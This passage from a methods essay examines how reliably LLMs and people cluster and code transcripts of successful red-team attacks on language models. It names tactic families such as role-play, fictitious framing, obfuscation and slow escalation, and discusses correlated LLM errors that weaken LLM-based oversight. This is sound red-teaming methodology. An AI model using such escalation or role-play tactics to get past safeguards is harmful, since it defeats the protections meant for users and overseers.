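Agreement also tends to be higher for broad categories than for narrow ones. In *AutoPI*, F1, which combines precision and recall into one score, was 0.89 for techniques and 0.95 for the broad classes above them. Some narrow categories also have few examples. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* has labels for 21 techniques, but six have fewer than 35 instances and four have fewer than ten, so the benchmark uses only the broader tactics.

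A broad label such as "persuasion" may be enough to decide which engineer should look at a set of transcripts, but someone who wants to fix a weakness to false claims of authority needs to know how reliable the label for that tactic is.

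## Studies of groups formed without a category list

In all of those comparisons, someone had already chosen the categories. An LLM that groups transcripts without a list has to choose them too, and it can make mistakes that a labelling test would miss. For example, it might consistently sort attacks by the crime they mention when the red team wanted to know how the attacks worked.

Several teams have grouped adversarial text automatically. In a large early example, Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter (2024, *Risk and Response in Large Language Models*) grouped 38,961 conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to get harmful output from Anthropic's models. Most of the attempts failed, and only 8,934 received the top success rating.

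### How BERTopic and HDBSCAN form groups

Harandizadeh and colleagues used BERTopic, a chain of existing tools that Maarten Grootendorst published in 2022. An embedding model first turns each transcript into 768 numbers. By default, this model reads only the first 384 tokens (a little under 300 words). That covers much of a short exchange, but in the customs officer transcript the model might stop reading while the two are still discussing coffee.

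Another tool, UMAP, compresses the 768 numbers to five while keeping each transcript near its closest neighbours as far as possible. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then forms groups from the compressed positions. Last, BERTopic lists the words that are common in each group and rare in the others. These keywords help people name a group but do not affect which transcripts belong to it.

HDBSCAN groups texts in regions where they lie close together and leaves texts in sparse regions ungrouped, as outliers. Unlike k-means, it determines the number of groups from the data, and the analyst mainly chooses a minimum group size.

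Suppose nine transcripts lie along a line at positions 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 11, 12, 13 and 30, and the minimum group size is three. HDBSCAN first measures how isolated each transcript is, for instance by the distance to its second-nearest neighbour. This neighbour distance is 1 or 2 for the first eight transcripts and 18 for the one at 30. HDBSCAN then replaces the distance between two transcripts with the largest of their actual distance and their two neighbour distances. The gap between 4 and 10 stays at 6, but the gap between 13 and 30 grows from 17 to 18.

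Next, the algorithm joins all nine transcripts with the shortest possible set of links, then cuts the links from longest to shortest. Cutting the link of length 18 detaches the transcript at 30, which can't form a group alone and becomes an outlier. Cutting the link of length 6 leaves two groups of four. Cutting the links of length 2 breaks both groups into pieces of fewer than three transcripts, so the groups end there.

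HDBSCAN decides which groups to keep by scoring how long each one lasted during the cutting. For each member, it takes 1 divided by the distance at which the member dropped out, minus 1 divided by the distance at which the group appeared, and adds up the results. Each group of four scores 4 × (1/2 − 1/6) = 1.33. Together they score 2.67, while the undivided set scores 1.39, so HDBSCAN keeps the two groups. With a minimum group size of five, neither group would qualify, and HDBSCAN would label all nine transcripts as outliers under its usual settings.

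### What the groups contained

Harandizadeh and colleagues set the minimum group size at 150 transcripts. BERTopic grouped 27,596 transcripts into 38 topics and left the other 11,365 (29%) as outliers. The share of outliers was almost the same among the top-rated attacks as among the rest.

Nearly all the topics group attacks by subject matter. The three largest concern racism, theft and sex, and smaller ones concern bombs, home addresses, dogs and Donald Trump. No topic corresponds to role-play, persuasion or obfuscation. Requests for discriminatory remarks were split into separate topics for women, Jews, Christians and Muslims, although the attackers may have used the same technique each time.

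People checked these groups only indirectly. Crowdworkers had tagged 742 of the transcripts, about 1.9%. The researchers matched each topic to a tag by hand, and each tag to one of five broad types of risk, such as malicious uses. For each type, they calculated kappa between the algorithm's assignments and the crowdworkers' tags. They report very high agreement for three types and poor agreement for misinformation and for harms from interacting with a chatbot. They dropped those two types from the rest of the study.

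This test is lenient. A conversation about selling drugs would have counted as correct even in the theft topic, because both topics belong to malicious uses. The test also uses fixed categories of harm, so it can't show whether people would have formed the same 38 groups.

The HDBSCAN analysis in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* produced groups of attack methods. The study's software combined harmful queries with short written descriptions of tactics, so the researchers could cluster the descriptions separately from the queries. The largest of the nine tactic families were fictitious framing (31%), role-playing (27%) and obfuscation (22%). A red team's transcripts don't usually come with a separate description of the tactic, so this result provides little evidence about clustering whole conversations.

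The number of groups also depended on the attack software's settings. A cautious setting produced 1,552 successful attacks and 14 groups of queries. A more aggressive setting produced 4,500 successes and 24 groups, although it used fewer distinct queries (1,052 against 1,321). The researchers attribute the additional groups to the larger number of successes. A rise in a red team's monthly count of groups may therefore only mean that the team collected more transcripts.

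The researchers report no human check of these groups. They note that the groups resemble those in an earlier study, but their queries and tactics came from that study's collection, so some resemblance was likely. A few of their examples could easily have fit other groups. The tactic of gradually revealing a harmful intention appears under obfuscation, although a human coder might call it slow escalation. A request for details of a named investor's Bitcoin holdings appears under financial fraud, although it looks more like a privacy violation.

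*The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) compares 14 embedding clusters of harmful prompts with a hand-made list of cyberattacks, which again concerns harm.

### Why embeddings follow subject matter

Embedding models typically learn from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. These pairs nearly always share a subject but only sometimes share a style or strategy. Most of the words in a transcript also concern its subject. The customs officer conversation repeatedly mentions airports, coffee and medicine, while only the order of the requests shows the escalation.

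Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, grouped 1,000 written solutions to school maths problems. Ordinary embeddings produced groups about time and distance, money, and counting objects. The researchers then asked a model that accepts instructions to represent each text by its style of step-by-step reasoning, but the groups were still about time, money and counting objects.

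They had more success with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an LLM's internal activity into thousands of features with readable labels. They kept the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning" and clustered the solutions on those alone. One group contained solutions that order their steps with "first" and "then", another those that connect their reasoning with "so" and "since", and a third those that go straight to the calculations. In a further test on 960 artificial news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style, the ordinary and instructed embeddings again grouped the paragraphs by topic.

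When Jiang and colleagues searched for a model stuck in a repetitive loop, ordinary embeddings returned a text about repetitive loops, while the autoencoder returned one that actually repeated itself. A red team searching for conversations that use role-play could likewise get conversations that discuss it. But Jiang and colleagues didn't test adversarial text, and the company that supplied their autoencoder had removed many of the features related to harmful content.

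Embeddings retain some information besides the subject. In *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022), clusters learned from general web text were poor at predicting a text's author or topic, but became reasonably accurate when they were learned from texts that differed mainly in author or topic. The features that clusters capture therefore depend partly on how the texts in the collection differ. A red team could cluster only attacks that aim at the same harm, so that the attack method is one of the main remaining differences.

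*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) removes the effect of the request's subject more directly, by taking the difference between an LLM's internal activations for a harmful request with and without a jailbreak. These differences grouped clearly by type of jailbreak, and in some models related types, such as fictional ones, lay close together. However, most of the jailbreaks used the same wording for every request, which makes them easy to group. Red-team transcripts vary much more and rarely come with the same request without a jailbreak.

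### Summarising the method first

A simpler remedy is to tell an LLM what to look for before clustering. Tamkin and colleagues built Clio around this idea. An analyst chooses a "facet" of the conversations, such as the task the user wants done. The LLM briefly describes that facet of each conversation, and the software clusters the descriptions. If the facet were how the user tries to get around the model's restrictions, the same conversations would fall into different groups.

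A topic summary of the customs officer transcript might be "the user and the assistant perform a radio drama about smuggling", while a method summary might be "the user gives the assistant a character to play and slowly asks for more". The method summary contains nothing about customs or medicine, so its embedding should be close to those of other attacks that use the same method.

*Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (2025) describes a general version of this procedure, in which an LLM summarises about 3,000 sampled texts according to the user's instructions before the usual embedding and k-means. The stated reason is that ordinary embeddings of the full texts miss the distinctions the user asked for. Some older systems don't use embeddings. In one discussed in *Answer is All You Need* (2024), GPT-4 proposes groups to suit a stated goal and another LLM assigns the texts to them.

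Summarising does not determine how fine the groups should be. *ClusterLLM* (2023) treats this as a separate choice from the basis for grouping, such as topic, intent or emotion. To decide how fine to make the groups, it gives the LLM a few pairs of texts labelled by people.

The summaries also determine much of the grouping. If an LLM describes every fictional setup as "role-play", it has already grouped those attacks before k-means runs. If it leaves out the slow escalation, no clustering algorithm can recover that detail. Disagreement with human coders may therefore come from the summaries, which a team can read and correct more easily than embeddings.

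None of these studies tests method summaries on attack transcripts that people have sorted into their own groups. The results on maths solutions make it plausible that summaries would help, but the size of the improvement is unknown.

### Coherence and placement checks

Developers of LLM grouping tools have tried various ways to show that their groups make sense. TopicGPT (2023) compared its topics with categories that people had already assigned, and TnT-LLM (2024) used human and LLM raters. More recent studies mostly ask people to judge groups that the software has already made.

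In a coherence check, people judge whether the members of a finished group belong together. For *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), two annotators rated the cohesion of groups of short texts from 1 to 5. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.44 over 100 cases, so judgments of coherence depend a good deal on the rater.

A coherent group may also be based on the wrong feature. Transcripts about stolen cars form a coherent group even if the attackers used six different methods. Some pipelines, such as the one in *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026), can also discard clusters that an LLM finds incoherent, so average coherence rises even though no more texts are grouped correctly.

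A coherence check can't reveal transcripts that are missing from a group. The annotators for *What and Whose Knowledge?* therefore also judged whether other texts belonged in each group. They agreed in 87% of 360 cases, not corrected for chance.

In a placement check, people receive the LLM's groups and either place transcripts in them or judge the LLM's placements. In *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs*, two experts judged whether the assigned theme fit each of 1,000 social media posts. Their kappa of 0.82 measures how well they agreed with each other about the fit. They did not have to say what themes they would have chosen.

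*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) applies a similar check to published attacks on LLMs. People judged 92% of 200 placements in a taxonomy to be correct. Two people coded 115 attacks, and kappa was 0.70 for the narrowest categories. These figures are useful to anyone who wants to use that taxonomy, but they measure placement in a fixed list of categories.

The wrong grouping can even score higher on a placement check. Jiang and colleagues gave an LLM only the descriptions of their groups of maths solutions and had it place each solution again. Averaged over three groups per method, the LLM returned 78% of the original members to their group for groups made with ordinary embeddings, 79% for those made with instructed embeddings, and 68% for those based on reasoning style. The groups that did not follow the instruction scored higher, probably because a problem about money is easier to recognise than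 a style of reasoning.

Artificial data can replace human judgement in some tests, but it has a similar weakness. Clio's 94% on artificial chats reflects only whether its small clusters ended up under the right broad category. Those categories were topics, and each chat had one known source. Attack transcripts that combine four methods would be much harder to cluster, and generating them from a list of known methods would again test only the methods on the list.

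### Comparisons with groups people made unaided

Open grouping needs a different test. People group the transcripts without seeing the LLM's groups, and researchers then compare the two partitions. In *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis*, Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues (2026) did this with 903 answers from a survey of PhD students. Five people and GPT-5.4 separately gave the answers short codes and then merged the codes into themes. An answer could have several codes, so the researchers recorded which answers shared codes before calculating the adjusted Rand index (ARI).

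| Survey question | Answers | ARI for codes | ARI for themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making doctoral education more accessible | 266 | 0.44 | – |
| Improving students' finances | 199 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Improving well-being | 173 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Barriers to mobility, if any | 146 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Personal experience | 64 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Anything else | 55 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Average | | 0.61 | 0.54 |

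The average for codes gives the 55 answers to the last question as much weight as the 266 answers to the first. Weighting by the number of answers lowers it to 0.56. The two highest values come from questions that invite answers like "none" or "no". If many students replied that way, any coder would have grouped those replies together, and one large, easy group can raise the ARI considerably.

The study by Bergmann and colleagues has no human baseline for the LLM's score of 0.61, because only one person coded each question. They argue that the LLM came close to human consistency because the human coders scored 0.68, but that score compares each person's codes with the same person's themes. Since the themes are merged codes, the score mainly reflects how much merging the person did.

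After finishing, the human coders looked at the LLM's results, and all of them said the results reflected their own categories. This included the person who coded the answers about finances, where the ARI was 0.35 for codes and 0.31 for themes. That coder may have found the LLM's groups a reasonable alternative, or may not have noticed the differences. A study that asked only for the coders' opinions would have missed the low agreement.

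*Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026) applies the same kind of comparison to research on human–robot interaction, using adjusted mutual information for both themes and subthemes. It takes the larger of the two groupings' entropies as the maximum possible mutual information, which penalises differences in level of detail more than taking their average does.

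Human baselines for this task vary widely. *HUME* (2025) had two people cluster the same 30 texts from each of several collections. Their ARI was 0.91 for texts about cities, 0.42 for Reddit posts, 0.15 for English texts from SIB200 and −0.001 for academic papers. On the academic papers, the best embedding model scored 84.6% and the people scored 49.2%. Even a capable LLM could appear to perform badly on such material if compared only with one person's groups.

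Two searches of arXiv, a server for research preprints, found no study that compares how an LLM groups transcripts of successful attacks with how people group them unaided. The searches did not cover the wider web, medical databases or news, so such a study may exist elsewhere, and companies may have made this comparison privately.

Inie and colleagues mention an earlier project that sorted 78 jailbreak prompts from a public website into ten patterns by hand. An LLM could group the same prompts, but they are single prompts rather than whole conversations, and one published set of groups provides no baseline for agreement between human coders.

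## Whether human and LLM coders are independent

Agreement between coders is informative only if it comes from the transcripts. When two people separately code the customs officer transcript as slow escalation, they have probably both noticed the escalation. The same agreement is much weaker evidence if one copied the other or if both had just read the same LLM summary.

Coding is independent if coders don't see each other's codes or settle cases together before researchers calculate agreement. This is a yes-or-no property of a study's procedure.

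The chance term in kappa assumes a different kind of independence, in which each coder draws labels at random without looking at the transcripts. This assumption supplies a baseline and isn't meant to describe how coders work. Good coders should agree far more often than the baseline because they are responding to the same text.

Coders who never meet can still make the same mistakes, for example because they learned from the same sources. Suppose two categories are equally common and two coders are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 68% of the transcripts and kappa is 0.36. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they agree on 84% and kappa is 0.68, although neither coder is more accurate.

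### Before and after discussion

Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* how much discussion can change an agreement figure. Their benchmark contains 240 web payloads (text that someone puts into a request to a website), 40 of them harmless. Three security experts scored explanations of the sender's aim from 0 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and attention to context.

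| Stage | Agreement on the total score |
|---|---|
| Three experts score separately | weighted kappa 0.223–0.409 |
| They score again with stricter rules | weighted kappa 0.53–0.65 |
| They receive feedback, discuss and settle the scores | weighted kappa 0.929–0.967 |
| A fourth expert checks 200 settled scores | intraclass correlation 0.854 |

The ranges cover the three possible pairs of experts. The intraclass correlation is a coefficient for numerical scores, and 1 again means perfect agreement.

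The first-round figures show how well the original instructions worked before the experts had compared notes. The instructions generally worked badly, but the experts did agree fairly well about attention to context, with unweighted kappas of 0.71 to 0.80. On completeness, one pair agreed slightly less than expected by chance. The stricter rules probably produced much of the gain in agreement in the next round, but the experts were also rescoring payloads they already knew.

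A kappa of 0.929 to 0.967 after discussion mostly shows that the experts came to agree. It would be just as high if two of them had given in to the third. Sun and colleagues say these values describe convergence and are not evidence of independent reliability.

The fourth expert had taken no part in the discussion, and so would tend to score differently if the other three had reached an understanding that they never wrote into the rules. Unlike the first round, this check compares one person's scores under the finished rules with settled scores, which are usually steadier than any individual's. It doesn't show how well two new experts would agree. The term "re-verification" doesn't make clear whether the fourth expert could see the settled scores, which would weaken the check.

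The rules worked less well on a second set of 180 new records, in which most of the attacks came from the logs of working firewalls. A fourth expert rechecked 60 records, and the intraclass correlation was 0.589. Two experts also decided whether each attack in this set was obfuscated. Their kappa was 0.40 in one batch and 0.61 in the other, and rose to 1.00 after they settled their differences. Reporting only the last figure would hide the trouble the two experts had in recognising obfuscation.

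Calibration, in which coders work through examples together until they understand the codebook in the same way, is still worth doing because it usually improves the codebook. But it has to come before the measurement and use different transcripts. Otherwise, the coefficient partly measures how well the coders remember what they agreed on.

Some studies handle this well by using the labels annotators gave before discussing their differences. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports agreement on these labels, on the grounds that later consensus doesn't show how reliable the scoring rules were. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), people agreed on 79.2% of labels, with an alpha of 0.585, before reaching a consensus through discussion. The study compares an LLM with the individual labels from before that discussion, so the human baseline and the LLM's score are based on the same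 kind of label.

### When people see the LLM's codes

A common way to save time is to let the LLM code first and have a person correct its codes. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) tested this with four policy experts and transcripts of interviews about AI policy in India.

In one part of the study, the experts drew up lists of topics, a task close to open grouping. Two worked alone and found 14 and 21 topics, which they combined into a list of 27. The other two received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4 and ended up with 12, mostly by merging or deleting GPT-4's topics and adding few of their own. Each expert had an assigned interview, which may explain some of the difference. All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five of which were not on GPT-4's list. One of the five was policing and surveillance, which the experts defended strongly even though it took up little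 of the text.

In the other part, the experts assigned these 20 topics to the paragraphs of four new interviews. Each expert coded one interview with GPT-4's suggestions and one without. These are their kappas with GPT-4:

| Expert | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Average | 0.44 | 0.72 |

Choi and colleagues attribute the increase to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. All four experts moved towards GPT-4, by amounts ranging from almost nothing to 0.55. The study reports a very small p-value, but the calculation treats every paragraph as separate evidence. With four experts, the result is only suggestive, because all four would move towards GPT-4 by chance about one time in sixteen.

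Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found the same effect in a much larger experiment. They preregistered the study and recruited 410 crowdworkers, who made more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part, five people labelled each of 200 quotes from conversations about COVID-19 in New York, using a codebook with 20 labels. Some saw only the quote. Others also saw GPT-4's suggestions, shown as plain text, as text attributed to an AI, or as labels already highlighted on the screen.

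A majority of the five people chose 40% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 81% to 87% with them. All five chose the same GPT-4 label 8% of the time without suggestions and 38% of the time when the labels were already highlighted.

The suggestions also made GPT-4 look like a better coder. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons. For the health education and support label, F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

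Inattention doesn't seem to explain this, because people with suggestions failed simple test questions no more often than people without them. Many of the quotes probably had several defensible labels, and accepting one is easier than thinking of another. The same could easily happen with attack transcripts. A person who sees "role-play" next to the customs officer transcript will probably accept it, since the transcript does contain role-play, and may never consider whether slow escalation would be a better label.

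Suggestions can raise the human baseline too. Suppose two people and an LLM sort transcripts into two equally common categories, and any two of them agree on 70%, for a kappa of 0.40. If both people now accept the LLM's label without thinking on the same half of the transcripts, they will agree with each other on 85%, for a kappa of 0.70, and each will have the same kappa with the LLM. The LLM would appear to match people as well as they match each other, and both figures would be inflated.

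A much smaller test seems to point the other way. For *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked an LLM's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 texts, and agreement was 70% to 80%. When they worked without the LLM's labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing the labels. With 40 texts, though, a small fall is hard to tell from a moderate one. Anchoring may also be weaker when people would agree with the LLM anyway, because its suggestions can change fewer of their answers.

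LLMs can also influence human coders through the categories those coders use. For example, the 27 strategies from the 2026 competition on attacks against AI agents began as cluster names that an LLM wrote. People who code with that list use categories that LLMs helped choose, even if they never see an LLM's code for any transcript.

### Why six LLMs are not six coders

Some teams use several LLMs and treat agreement between them as a sign that the codes are right. Suppose people sort 40 transcripts into 20 cases of role-play and 20 of persuasion. Six LLMs have all learned the same bad rule, which is to code role-play whenever the text mentions someone's job. Jobs come up in half the role-play transcripts and half the persuasion transcripts:

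| | Six LLMs: role-play | Six LLMs: persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| People: role-play | 10 | 10 |
| People: persuasion | 10 | 10 |

The six LLMs agree on every transcript, so Fleiss' kappa among them is 1. Each LLM matches the human coders on half the transcripts, as expected by chance, so kappa between any LLM and the human coders is 0. Taking the LLMs' majority label wouldn't improve this agreement, because all six always give the same label.

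Pooling all the coders makes the problem harder to see. Adding the human codes as a seventh coder gives an overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.71, but 15 of the 21 pairs of coders consist of two LLMs, and those pairs always agree.

Real LLMs don't overlap this completely, but they share many errors. In the audit where six LLMs sorted harmful prompts, they never gave USB-based attacks the label that the experts agreed on. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors on multiple-choice questions. It looked only at questions both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on most questions by being right.

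When two models on a leaderboard of 71 were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13%. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models should agree more often than they would by picking at random. But models from the same company shared more errors, as did pairs of more accurate models, including those from different companies.

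Goel, Strüber and colleagues correct for accuracy in a different way (*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, 2025). They call two models independent if each is right on a random set of questions whose size depends on the model's accuracy. Two coders who are each right 90% of the time on two equally common categories, with unrelated errors, agree on 82% of cases. Kappa is 0.64, because it counts agreement on right answers as agreement beyond chance. Goel and colleagues' measure is 0, because accuracy alone explains the 82%. A value above 0 means the coders share more answers than their accuracy predicts.

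They applied this measure to 130 models and found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable, even between models from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. A red team therefore can't assume that more capable LLMs will be more independent coders, although they may well be more accurate.

Another way to express the problem is to ask how many independent coders a group of LLMs is worth. If k coders' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be without correlation. The group is then worth

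k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent coders. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used this formula for nine LLMs that judged how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it contradicts it. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used it for LLMs that chose the better of two answers.

| Group of LLMs | Average error correlation | Worth in independent coders |
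|---|---|---|
| Nine LLMs from seven model families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five smaller open models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

At a correlation of 0.39, any number of LLMs would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent coders. When all nine LLMs in Kohli's study agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. "Wrong" means different from the majority of 100 people, so some of these errors may be a shared reading of an ambiguous sentence. A shared reading that differs from people's is still a problem for a red team that wants to know whether an LLM groups attacks the way people do.

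Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent coders on the same material. That may be too high, because Kohli drew labels at random from the pool of 100, so the estimate can't account for habits that particular people share.

Using LLMs from different companies or changing the prompt didn't make their errors independent. In Kohli's study, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies, and asking the LLMs to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Mixing strong and weak models helped more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim combined six frontier LLMs with five smaller open ones, and the group was equivalent to 3.8 independent coders, compared with 1.9 for the frontier LLMs alone. But the formula measures independence, not accuracy, and the majority vote of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was slightly more accurate than the mixed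 group's, at 93.3% against 91.5%.

The average correlation can also mislead. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found that when errors are concentrated in a few of the LLMs, the average can fall while the majority vote gets worse.

LLMs can also disagree a great deal. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three LLMs given identical prompts had an average kappa of only 0.118. Low agreement is a sign that at least some of the coders are unreliable, but high agreement is harder to interpret because accurate coders and coders using the same bad rule can both produce it.

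Running one LLM several times is an even weaker test. Sun and colleagues ran each of four LLMs twice, and each gave the same attack type in both runs 98% to 99% of the time. This shows that the output is stable, but an LLM that repeated the same errors in both runs would agree with itself just as often.

Shared errors also affect studies that use one LLM's labels as the reference for another. Kim and colleagues found that LLM judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. In Schroeder and colleagues' data, Llama had an F1 of 0.62 against GPT-4's labels but only 0.44 against the labels of people who worked without suggestions. Using GPT-4's labels in place of human labels would therefore have considerably overstated how well Llama coded.

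### Sources that people and LLMs share

A human coder can lose independence from the LLM without seeing its labels, most obviously by reading its summaries instead of the transcripts. If the LLM's summary of the customs officer transcript mentions the radio drama but not the slow escalation, a person who reads only the summary will miss the escalation too. The human and the LLM will then agree on role-play, but both will have left out the escalation. Human coders need the full transcript if the comparison is meant to test the whole pipeline.

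Published taxonomies are a subtler source of dependence between LLM and human coders. LLMs have probably read many of the public lists of jailbreak methods during training, and experienced red teamers have read them too. Suppose one of those lists puts every emotional appeal under role-play. An LLM and a person who both learned the list will put emotional appeals there, perhaps even without a codebook. Their kappa will be high because they know the same list, whether or not it describes how the attacks work.

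Familiar labels can make agreement easier. Kohli used the standard names for the categories in his task because LLMs had learned them from training data. In Sun and colleagues' second set of payloads, the two experts who had struggled to agree on obfuscation had a kappa of 1.00 on the type of attack, using textbook categories that anyone in web security knows. They may have agreed because of shared training or because the textbook categories are clearer, and those categories do correspond to real technical differences. We can't tell which explanation is right from the kappa alone.

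There is more reason for doubt with attack methods, because the lists disagree about where one method ends and another begins. One partial test is to include transcripts of methods that became known only after the LLM's training ended and that the human coders haven't read about. If agreement drops sharply on those transcripts, familiarity with the lists probably explains some of the agreement on the others.

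Attack transcripts can also influence the LLM that codes them, because they contain text written to influence an LLM. Ordinary texts mostly don't pose this risk.

### The case for assisted coding

There are good reasons to let people see an LLM's codes. A person on their fiftieth transcript may skim a nine-turn conversation, and an LLM that points to the turn where the requests change could help them notice the escalation. Several experts in Choi and colleagues' study said the suggestions made them more efficient or prompted deeper thinking. Three of the four experts had usable timings, and their average speed rose from 96 to 225 words a minute. The crowdworkers in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment felt more confident but didn't get faster, although they also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions.

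A shift towards the LLM's codes could also be an improvement, if the LLM is right more often than a tired person. Neither experiment rules this out, because neither had correct answers that were independent of both people and LLMs. Some of the changes need checking, however. The crowdworkers who worked alone applied the label "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotes, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text applied it to 19. Somebody would have to read the additional quotes to find out whether GPT-4's suggestions identified quotes that people had missed or applied the label too freely.

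A red team that only wants a usable set of groups can reasonably use assisted coding and check the doubtful cases. But it can't use the assisted codes as evidence that the LLM groups transcripts as people would, because the coders saw the LLM's codes first. It also can't use agreement between two assisted coders as a human baseline. Measuring either kind of agreement requires some transcripts that people have coded without help, and even a modest sample of those would be better evidence than thousands of transcripts where people corrected the LLM's codes.

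## How to design and report a reliability study

Suppose a red team has 1,000 transcripts of successful attacks. An LLM has coded the method used in each one, and the team wants to know whether people would have coded them the same way. If two colleagues code a hundred of the transcripts and the team calculates kappa, whether the result is informative depends on decisions the team makes before anyone starts reading.

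### The question and the unit

In *Handbook of Inter-Rater Reliability*, Gwet (2021) describes a study of triage nurses, who decide how urgently pregnant women need care. He advises specifying which women and nurses the study is about before recruiting anyone. He writes that a common mistake is to find a few raters first and specify the wider group of raters afterwards.

For the red team, the transcripts might be every attack that the success judge accepted this quarter, and the coders might be anyone on the team who could do this work. If the only coders are the two people who wrote the codebook, a kappa of 0.85 shows that those two apply it similarly, but a new colleague using the same codebook might agree with them much less.

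The unit of coding is usually the whole transcript, but if one attacker sent the same template thirty times, coding the template once may make more sense. The human coders and the LLM also need the same rule about whether to record one method or several. GPT-5's low recall on the Rome students' attacks may have come partly from a mismatch in this rule.

### The codebook and the prompt

The team should write the codebook using transcripts it will not use in the test. In the study by Camporese and colleagues, the four annotators first read some comments separately and made up their own codes. They then agreed on names, and agreed on formal definitions only after each had marked a large share of the comments. Ideally, annotators would finish all their coding before discussing it, but in one author's experience they stop to meet once too many doubtful cases pile up, which does no harm on practice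 transcripts.

The LLM's prompt and the number of groups in a clustering pipeline need the same separation. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs could replace human annotators on 20 datasets. LLMs passed in 71 of 201 cases with a default prompting technique, and in 95 when each LLM used whichever technique worked best. Some of the extra passes may be due to better prompts and others to luck. A team that tries five prompts on its test transcripts and reports the best result can't tell whether that prompt is better or was just lucky.

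Transcripts from one attacker should all go into the same set, either practice or test. Otherwise the LLM may be tested on a near copy of an example from its prompt. Published data carry a similar risk. Camporese and colleagues looked for unpublished annotations because they thought the LLMs had probably seen the public ones in training.

### Drawing the sample

A simple random sample of the remaining transcripts is easy to defend. If the team has already run the LLM several times, it can also sample more heavily from transcripts on which the runs disagree, as long as it corrects for the oversampling later.

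Say the runs all agree on 800 of the 1,000 transcripts and split on the other 200. The team draws 100 from each set for people to code. The LLM's majority code matches the human code on 90% of the transcripts where the runs agreed and on 55% of those where they split. Pooling the 200 coded transcripts gives 72.5%, which is too low, because difficult transcripts make up half the sample and only a fifth of the collection. The weighted figure is

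0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 55% = 83%

Each coded transcript from the larger set stands for eight transcripts, and each one from the smaller set stands for two. Kappa and the human baseline need the same weights. For kappa, the weights go into the table of codes before chance agreement is calculated.

The advantage of this design is that people read 100 difficult transcripts, instead of the roughly 40 that a random sample of 200 would have contained. It barely improves the overall estimate, which has a margin of error of about five percentage points, much the same as with the random sample.

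Oversampling transcripts that the LLM gave a rare code shows how many of those codes are false alarms, but not how often the LLM missed the attack method that code describes, because the missed cases are among the transcripts with other codes.

### Blind coding

At least two people should code every sampled transcript, or three if the team plans to run one of the replacement tests described below. Coders work from the full transcript and don't see each other's codes, the LLM's codes or summaries, or whether the LLM runs agreed. People who see an LLM's suggestions tend to adopt them. It also helps to give each coder the transcripts in a different random order, so that they don't all reach the same ones when tired.

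At five minutes each, 200 transcripts take one person nearly 17 hours. If that is too much, several people can code overlapping parts of the sample, and the team can measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which allows missing codes. Asking coders to note the turn they based each code on adds little work and makes disagreements much easier to understand.

### Running the LLM several times

LLM output is partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), a study of data analysis by LLMs, found that researchers can't assume identical results even at a temperature of zero, which should make the output repeatable.

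Variation between runs can matter. *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026) ran each configuration ten times, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's kappa ranged from 0.363 to 0.468, enough to change the label from "fair" to "moderate". Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-Chat varied about half as much. In *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026), ten runs gave nearly the same results, probably because the prompt defined every variable. Five runs seem a reasonable start, with more if the results differ noticeably.

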